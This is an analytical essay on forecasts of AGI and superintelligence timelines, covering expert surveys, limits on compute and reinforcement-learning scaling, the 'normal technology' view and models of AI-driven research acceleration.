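The 56-year gap between 2042 and 2098 is about three times as large as the total change in the HLMI date since 2016, so both dates are weak evidence of when these milestones will happen. The change over time is better evidence, because much of the effect of wording should cancel out when AI Impacts repeats the same questions. Researchers as a group have come to expect full automation much sooner than they did in 2022. Their date for it went from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024, and their date for HLMI also moved earlier each time.

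### Who replies, and who doesn't

Critics have long suspected that the survey attracts people who already worry about advanced AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. If such people are more likely to reply and also expect HLMI sooner, the published date is too early.

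Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers these complaints in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025). She says the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that AI Impacts pays respondents and sends many reminders so that people without strong opinions also take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to reply. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which she takes as a rough upper limit on the safety researchers' share.

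Most of her replies defend the survey's figures on extinction risk, but the same upper limit can be applied to the dates. If all of those 10.3% had named the earliest years in the sample, removing them would raise the median wait for an even chance of HLMI from 20 years to about 24 (interpolating between the percentiles in the raw data). This worst-case change is small compared with the effect of asking about occupations instead of tasks.

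The response rate for the AI Impacts survey was 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, had a rate of 4%. AI Impacts therefore did about as well as anyone could expect, but the people who didn't reply may still have different views from those who did.

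In 2023 AI Impacts looked up many of the people who had not responded to its survey, which provides some direct evidence of response bias. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the pool. Grace concludes that a sample without these biases would probably have given an earlier date.

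Employees of the leading AI companies are a bigger omission. AI Impacts acknowledges that it probably reached too few of them, since those companies publish less and less at the venues it draws its list from. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025, and found the academics more sceptical about explosive growth. The sample was small and the question was different, but the finding implies that a survey with more company staff would give earlier dates. It is less clear that those dates would be more accurate, since company researchers probably share their leaders' optimism as well as their inside knowledge.

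The answers to the 2024 survey were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published it in September 2026. They were collected before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour time horizon, and Claude Mythos Preview has since reached at least 16 hours. Only a new survey can show whether respondents' forecasts have changed. Past shifts to earlier dates don't justify assuming another one, because a forecaster who expects to hold an earlier date next year already has a reason to adopt it now.

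The Cybernews poll from October 2026 is newer and asked for dates. Playtech reports that 24.3% of the researchers expected AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Counting the 22.3% who thought it already existed, about two-thirds expected AGI by 2031, and the median answer falls between 2029 and 2031. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 respondents at random, the two-thirds figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The poll's definition of AGI is also far looser than HLMI, with no condition on cost and no requirement that machines can do every task. Some of the gap between the poll's median and 2042 probably reflects two years of progress, but we can't tell how much from the poll.

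Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks more careful analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact dates.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Because the institute can ask the same people again, it can tell whether individuals have changed their minds, whereas a change in AI Impacts' results could also come from a change in who replied.

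The panel's AGI dates come from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by 0.8, as before, gives their overall chances:

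| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Multiplying the superforecasters' conditional figure by 0.8 gives an overall chance of 40% by 2047. A report that "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore repeats the published number correctly but gives a date several years too early.

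The institute itself once made a more serious mistake of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. A reader objected that panellists had not given that probability. The institute had asked them to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. A panellist could be certain that 23% would choose "rapid" while also being certain that those people would be wrong. The institute has since changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose that scenario.

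The AGI question also depends on the panel's future opinion, but for this question the institute asked directly for the probability that a majority would agree that AGI exists. The 80% is therefore a real probability, but of that agreement, which might come some time after AGI does.

The panel is also far from unanimous. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. If all the experts agreed on a central estimate, about half of the spread would remain.

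Superforecasters' estimates have risen considerably since 2022. In that year's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also run by the institute, they put the chance of AGI at about 1% by 2030 and 21% by 2050. The 2026 panel's 40% by 2047 is nearly double the 2050 estimate, for a date three years earlier. The comparison is only approximate because the two groups of superforecasters and the questions were different. Answers to a repeated LEAP question shifted in the same direction. Panellists rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, in summer 2025 and again nine months later. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.2 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

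### From long software tasks to every desk job

LEAP's panellists forecast AGI around 2050, but they expect AI to keep improving and to excel at some tasks long before then. Asked in the same survey when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, the experts gave a median answer of 2030 and the superforecasters 2028. Both groups therefore leave about two decades between that milestone and AGI. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics.

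Much of this delay is understandable given the institute's definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation. The hardest occupation therefore determines the date. If there were 300 occupations, and by some year AI had a 99% chance of meeting the standard in each, independent of the others, the chance of meeting it in all of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Real occupations overlap heavily and progress in one usually helps in others, so the true chance would be much higher. It would still be below 99%, and reaching 99% for all occupations together can take years longer.

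The need for reliability adds to the wait. An agent that completes 80% of its assignments is useful to a software company that can test the results, but a hospital administrator or tax lawyer who failed at one assignment in five would be well below the 90th percentile. Developers rely on automatic checks of answers to train models by reinforcement learning, and fewer such checks exist for work outside software. The result of a decision such as hiring someone or settling a lawsuit often becomes clear only after months or years. A system that meets the standard only by computing for a very long time on each task may also exceed the cost limit of five times as much as a person.

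The definition is so demanding that AI could transform society without meeting it. On average, LEAP's experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as agriculture did, and an 11% chance that it will matter as much as the rise of humans. The combined 35% is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that their median answers imply, though the comparison is rough because the first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians. Some of the disagreement between people who say 2030 and people who say 2050 may therefore be about what counts as AGI.

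The panel's near-term forecasts were slow even for software. While the survey was still open, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes (Naam's figure is about 4 hours). An eight-hour horizon is less than one and a half doublings beyond METR's figure. At seven months per doubling, the slowest of METR's rates, a model would reach it in early 2027, three years before the experts' median. Todd, who scored forecasts of the past 18 months, also finds that experts underestimated progress and that superforecasters underestimated it even more.

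Correcting that error would not by itself bring the panel's AGI date close to 2030. If experts moved the software milestone from 2030 to 2027 and kept the rest of their reasoning, their conditional median would move from 2050 to 2047. The AGI date depends almost entirely on the twenty years after that milestone. People who expect AGI around 2030 think AI's own contribution to AI research would shorten that period to a few years. To keep a two-decade gap, the panel's median expert has to believe either that this feedback will be weak or that many occupations depend on things that faster AI research can't supply, such as experience of how particular people and institutions behave.

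## The case that present methods will slow down or fall short

Some people expect the recent pace of AI progress to end before AI can do every desk job. Money, chips, electricity and data may run short. Language models may be the wrong kind of system. Or AI may keep improving while companies take decades to make real use of it. These arguments predict different things, though people often treat them as one. A shortage of money or chips would slow any method that needs a lot of computing power. If language models are the wrong method, more money won't help much. Slow adoption would delay AI's effects on the economy even if AI research met no obstacle.

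### Limits on compute, power, data and money

Training compute, the computing power used to train a model, can't keep growing at its recent rate for another decade. If it grows fivefold a year, close to the recent pace for the largest models, a training run five years from now will use 5⁵ = 3,125 times as much. Even if a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $580 billion after five years and $340 trillion after ten, roughly three times what the whole world produces in a year. People disagree about when growth will slow and how much AI progress depends on that growth.

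An online essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that companies can't keep increasing training compute at the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. It also expects natural text for training to run out around then. Training compute would then grow three to four times more slowly, and it would take another 20 to 25 years to repeat the scaling of the six years after ChatGPT. The arithmetic holds, since compute that grows 3.5 times a year increases about 1,800-fold in six years, and the same increase takes 22 years at 1.4 times a year.

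Construction may also slow AI progress. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Second and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, argues that as lead times (the delay between deciding on a project and having it running) get longer, companies can move up to bigger data centres less often. Local opposition could add to the delay. The *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) notes that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

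Constantin mainly discusses a report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The 12 members of the 2026 panel concluded that developers are running short of new, high-quality data for scaling and that compute for the leading models costs too much. They also wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way", because the economic gains don't show up in macroeconomic data or company returns. If investors come to agree, a lack of funding could limit scaling before a shortage of chips does.

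But the panel expects better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to take over from sheer size as the source of progress, and it did not forecast a stall. The last of its 12 conclusions, as listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), is that the next five years should be as surprising as the past five if the current pace continues.

### Ord's forecast of a slowdown from 2027

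Much of the progress that used to come from bigger pretraining runs now comes from longer reasoning and reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord argues that these are a poor substitute. He starts from two charts of scores on a mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model compute 100 times longer per answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI's chart for a later model, o3, fits this pattern.

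Ord then adds other researchers' estimates of how longer reasoning compares with pretraining, and arrives at these rough equivalents:

| Improvement | More pretraining | More compute per answer | More reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition score from 20% to 80% | no estimate | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One step in the series from GPT-1 to GPT-4 | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

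Companies could afford such inefficient reinforcement learning because they began with so little of it. If it starts at 1% of the pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by less than a tenth. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equality by July 2025. Ord estimates that a further millionfold increase would take five years of the world's electricity production. The remaining option is to have models reason for longer, which companies have to pay for every time someone uses the model.

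In October 2025 Ord thought that one more tenfold increase would end cheap gains from reinforcement learning. In *The Scaling Series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he allowed for a second tenfold increase, since OpenAI had already paid for a pretraining run of that size. He predicted only a slight slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", and guessed that scaling would matter perhaps half as much as before.

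Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. It doubts the 10,000-fold figure, which rests on a few points read from charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one academic comparison, at much smaller scale, a newer training method improved more than twice as fast as a common older one. Doubling the slope would halve the number of tenfold increases needed, reducing 10,000 times to 100.

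Epoch AI also expects the high cost of longer reasoning to be temporary. The price of reaching a fixed level of ability has been falling by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year, so an agent that costs ten times too much at first would become affordable within 12 to 17 months. For example, one OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens (word fragments) of output in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Another needed 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI concedes that the trend may look faster than it is, because small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well on benchmarks.

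In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord made a related argument about METR's time horizons by dividing what an AI agent costs to do a task by the hours the task would take a person. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which is about what a human software engineer cost. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour. If leading models keep getting more expensive relative to people, METR's trend shows what models can do well before it is worth paying them to do it. Ord called this moderate evidence and warned that the OpenAI prices might be several times too high.

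Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the cost of AI relative to human labour, measured at each leading model's time horizon, had not risen from one model to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon doubled about every three months. Longer tasks use more compute, but they also take people longer. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more as a share of human cost. Measuring spending this way is the better test of Ord's claim, because a trend that continues under a tight spending cap can't be mainly the result of high spending.

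This evidence doesn't show whether progress will slow from 2027. Epoch's capability index was still rising steadily in September 2026, but Ord had predicted little change in the pace of progress that year. He also warned that benchmarks now overstate general progress, because reinforcement learning mostly improves skills whose results a program can check.

A slowdown would delay the advances forecast for 2030, but not past 2050. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months until the start of 2028 and progress then becomes three and a half times slower, a model would reach a one-year horizon around the start of 2030 instead of mid-2028. If the doubling time before the slowdown is seven months, the date would move from spring 2030 to early 2036. This is a harsh assumption, since algorithmic progress need not slow as much as spending does. Even on the timetable in *Slowdown After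 2028*, the industry would repeat the whole post-ChatGPT increase in compute by about 2050.

Ord's own dates are consistent with this. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and *Monday AI Radar 18* gives his 80% range as 3 to 100 years, so he sees a better than even chance by 2050 but also a real chance that it takes much longer. Forethought cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as an example of someone with long timelines. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

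### Whether language models are the wrong method

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* reports that 76% of the researchers who replied to its survey thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This is limited evidence about dates, because the survey statement didn't specify a year and concerned only the scaling of existing methods. Someone who expected a new method by 2030 and AGI by 2035 could give the same answer as someone who expected neither this century.

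Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes a system that would learn an internal model of the world, partly from video and other sensory data, and use it to predict the effects of its actions and plan ahead. LeCun thinks text alone contains too little information for a system to learn such a model.

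The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks are good at approximate answers but unreliable in unusual cases, where mistakes can matter most. He wanted to combine them with systems that manipulate explicit symbols and rules.

People who make this case can still point to failures. ČT24's Czech news report *Čína dotáhla USA ve vývoji AI, hlásí Stanfordova univerzita* says that Stanford's AI Index, an annual statistical review, found in 2026 that the best models read an analogue clock correctly only about half the time. Humanoid robots succeeded almost 90% of the time in simulations and public demonstrations, but only 12% when they tried the same tasks in real life. Ord, in his interview with Wiblin, expected at least one blatant error per hour of conversation with a leading model, and further errors that only a specialist would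 notice.

Yet models have also improved very quickly on tests meant to be hard for them. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the test, and its spring paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported a best score of 0.5% among the leading models. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI corrected the problem set between those dates, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but no correction could explain an increase that large.

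These results are strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models can only recombine familiar material. Neither test measures physical skill, and the results are little evidence of how often a model fails badly in ordinary use. FrontierMath also supplies the questions, so it does not test whether a model can come up with good ones. Ord was impressed when an AI system disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, but he doubts that such systems can yet tell which questions are interesting or invent a new field, as Claude Shannon did with information theory.

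A program can also mark the answers on both tests. Wiblin ranks the gap between such clean tasks and messy real work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure this gap are still rather odd experiments, such as simulated vending machine businesses and a real café and shop managed by AI.

The term "current approaches" is also getting harder to define, because leading AI systems now combine a language model with reinforcement learning, tools and software that manages the model's working context. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose to 99.9% when the foundation ran it with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. Critics could be right that a language model alone is not enough, and AGI could still arrive early because companies keep adding the missing parts.

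If something more basic is missing, the date of superintelligence depends on how long researchers take to find it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and ChatGPT followed five years later. At a similar pace, a replacement invented in the late 2030s could be in wide use well before 2050, and it would have far more computing hardware to run on. But the timing of fundamental ideas is hard to predict. Ord thinks much depends on whether AI research now needs mostly small improvements, which AI might make itself, or rare ideas as original as neural networks once were. Anyone who doubts superintelligence by 2050 on these grounds has to expect the search to take most of the next quarter-century.

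### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that AI may transform society, as did electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" technologies. They reject the view of AI as a separate, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent species. They expect AI's effects to follow the pace at which people and institutions change, which may be much slower than the pace at which models improve.

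In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from capability to economic effects into four steps: researchers invent a method such as the language model, developers build products with it, early users try them, and eventually people adapt how they live and work. A benchmark measures progress at the first step, so it can't show whether a hospital will trust a product or whether an insurer will reorganise its staff around it. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor gives the example of radiology, where demand for human doctors has lasted despite the spread of AI.

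Generative AI has spread quickly, but its effect on the wider economy is less clear. The co-directors of the AI Index, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), report that it reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Adoption among organisations rose to 88%. These figures include even the lightest use, however. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks but calls the evidence for whole economies "early and mixed". It estimates the annual benefit to American consumers, beyond what they pay, at $172 billion, which is a little over half a percent of US economic output.

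In response to the adoption figures, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that instant access to a tool doesn't make integrating it any quicker, as summarised in daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The weak economic effects support them so far. But three years is too short to tell whether adaptation will take one decade or several, and the speed of first use at least removes one of the delays that held back earlier technologies.

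Ord argues that even a superintelligent system would be delayed by its lack of experience. He compares the system to a brilliant new graduate, who would be the best candidate for any entry-level job but would know nothing of a particular company's culture and have no relationships there. Some of that experience takes calendar time to gain, because no number of copies can learn from events that haven't happened yet. He estimates that such a system would need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

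Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the word "superintelligence". According to a summary of their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they consider the idea incoherent because it blurs capability with power, and they hold that human power comes more from tools than from raw intelligence. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they argue that drastic policy measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather make society resilient to a range of outcomes.

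The objection has force against plans that assume a very capable system would automatically be very powerful, but less against a forecast that defines superintelligence by performance on cognitive tasks, which people could test without deciding how much power the system has. The normal-technology view may even leave room for such a system. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI, and expresses doubt that AI capable of this should be called normal.

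As a view about timing, the thesis is compatible with large economic effects by 2050. If AI takes two to four decades from ChatGPT's release in 2022, as factory electrification did, the productivity gains will arrive between 2042 and 2062. Superintelligence could exist years before those gains, particularly if AI companies use their own systems to speed up research, since they can do so without waiting for hospitals or insurers to adopt AI.

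## How long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take

A forecast of superintelligence by 2050 depends on when AGI will arrive and how long the step from AGI to superintelligence will take. AGI in 2030 followed by a 30-year step would put superintelligence in 2060, while AGI in 2045 followed by a two-year step would put it in 2047. Researchers have answered far fewer questions about the length of the step than about the date of AGI. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected 1,714 forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, but only 282 of how soon superintelligence would follow.

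### What researchers expect

In their 2012 and 2013 poll, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point. Respondents then estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within a given time of its arrival. The median estimate was 10% for within two years and 75% for within 30 years.

| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
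|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The hundred most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The 75% figure depends heavily on attendees of an AGI conference, who sent 42% of the replies. The most-cited authors thought superintelligence within 30 years was no more likely than not. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, which they think helps explain why those attendees replied more often.

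A decade later, AI Impacts asked how soon machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" after HLMI. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within 30. The lower long-run figure may reflect the harder target of "all professions" instead of "most professions", rather than greater scepticism among researchers. But the AI Impacts question also counts from a later point, because its HLMI already outperforms people at every task, so almost all the remaining progress is from better than humans to vastly better.

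The length of the step thus depends on how a forecaster defines both AGI and superintelligence. If a superintelligence only has to outperform the best human experts, a machine that met AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arguably already qualify, and one that met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI would come close. A system that met only the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter could still be far from superintelligence.

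AI Impacts asked two other groups of respondents related questions in 2023. One group gave a median 20% chance that technology would start improving about ten times faster within two years of HLMI, and a median 80% chance that this would happen within 30 years. The other group judged the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of the 299 people who replied, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

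Faster technological progress and superintelligence are separate events, and either could come first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) separately discusses progress in AI capabilities, a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion".

In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 22.3% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, but only 5.9% thought superintelligence did, Playtech reports. So at least 16% believed that AGI existed but superintelligence did not. About a fifth expected superintelligence in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years.

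### Combining the two estimates

Take an invented forecaster who gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving around 2030, a 25% chance around 2040 and a 20% chance around 2048, with the other 30% for later or never. For the step to superintelligence, the forecaster could use Müller and Bostrom's medians and let the chance rise in a straight line between two years and 30. If AGI arrives in 2030, that leaves 20 years until 2050, and the chance of superintelligence by then is

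10% + (18/28) × 65% ≈ 52%.

The forecaster could instead expect a much faster step. Suppose, again for illustration, that superintelligence has an 80% chance of following AGI within two years, 95% within ten and 97% within 20.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Superintelligence by 2050, slow step | Superintelligence by 2050, fast step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2030 | 25% | 52% | 97% |
| Around 2040 | 25% | 29% | 95% |
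| Around 2048 | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| Later or never | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | **22%** | **64%** |

Each overall figure is calculated by multiplying each row's chance by the matching chance in that column, then adding the results. The forecaster's AGI forecast is the same in both columns, but the chance of superintelligence by 2050 nearly triples. Changing the AGI date has a smaller effect. A forecaster who became certain that AGI would arrive in 2030, but still expected the slow step, would put the chance of superintelligence by 2050 at only 52%.

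The 22% is a rough estimate because Müller and Bostrom asked about only two points in time. It would be 40% if nearly all of the added probability between those points came in the first ten years, and 7% if it came after the twentieth year. Replacing their 75% with AI Impacts' 60%, while still assuming that the probability rises in a straight line between the two points, gives 19%.

The calculation also assumes that the step takes the same time whenever AGI arrives, although the two are probably linked. If AGI arrives by 2030 because AI has started to speed up AI research, that speedup should also shorten the step to superintelligence. Using the fast step for 2030 and the slow one for the later dates gives 33%. But AGI in 2048 would have far more computing hardware to run on, so it might improve faster.

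### AI that does AI research

The main argument for a fast step is that AI systems will take over AI research. Even if the number of chips stays fixed, researchers can still improve the software, meaning the algorithms and training methods that determine how much ability a company gets from its chips. With better software, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, and these improve the software again. But ideas get harder to find, which works against this loop because each improvement takes more research than the one before.

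In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) measure the returns to software research by *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling software quality also doubles the speed of research. If *r* is above 1, the research workforce then grows faster than the work needed for the next doubling, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, the work grows faster and progress slows, though it doesn't stop.

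In the simplest version of this model, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first takes six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | 27 years |
| 0.9 | 108% | 7 years |
| 1 | 100% | 5 years |
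| 1.2 | 89% | 3 years |
| 1.5 | 79% | just over 2 years |

Over ten doublings, an *r* of 0.9 and an *r* of 1.2 both give a step of a few years, compared with the 30 years in the surveys. Only a value well below 1 would stretch the step over decades, so which side of the threshold AI research falls on matters less than people tend to suggest.

The table still leaves out a lot. Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence, and *r* should fall as software approaches whatever limits it has. Some abilities may also depend on things other than software, such as workplace experience, which Ord's brilliant new graduate lacks.

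The threshold is also harder to reach while people still do part of the research. Doubling software quality then less than doubles the amount of research done, so *r* has to be higher than 1 for progress to become self-accelerating. So someone can consistently think that AI already helps AI research a great deal and that an intelligence explosion has not begun.

### Whether experiments would hold it back

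The most common objection to the feedback model is that AI research also needs experiments, which require chips. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results. The limited supply of computing power would then slow the feedback, however good the researchers were.

Economists describe this kind of problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers add nothing without a matching increase in experiments. The higher the elasticity, the more extra research effort can make up for a fixed supply of chips. If it is below 1, extra effort alone can raise research output only up to a limit.

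To illustrate, take a standard formula that gives labour and computing power equal weight, and increase labour a thousandfold while holding computing power fixed:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2 | 266 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers could at most double research output, so the feedback would speed up research once and then fade.

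Attempts to measure the elasticity haven't settled the dispute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. With their basic model, they found that labour and computing power could easily replace each other. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading AI models, and so of the most important experiments, they found that the two were complements, which implies an elasticity below 1. Both estimates covered the same companies and years, so the difference came from what the researchers counted as an experiment.

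People who expect a fast step reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments. A scientist with good judgement about which ideas to test, often called research taste, can learn more from ten runs than one with poor judgement learns from a hundred. If AI systems develop better taste than people, they would learn more from the same supply of chips. This argument is strong if small experiments can stand in for large ones, but weaker if a company can only find out whether some ideas work by training a model at full size.

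### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Anthropic divides the work of building a leading model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. AI has taken on engineering work faster than research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate.

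A rising share of the work is weaker evidence of acceleration than it may seem. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Even at 90%, the remaining tenth would limit the speed-up to ten times. But the index understates AI's contribution if Claude also helps people with the work they still lead.

Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They suggest that planners should revise their assumptions about longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of that research.

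METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on the pace of AI progress. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying the company, with access to benchmark results for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's Spanish-language report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

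The estimated speed-up varies considerably with the choice of data. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that if unreleased models are excluded, the data could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace.

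METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the improvement in real ability because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It added that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the current pace look fast by comparison.

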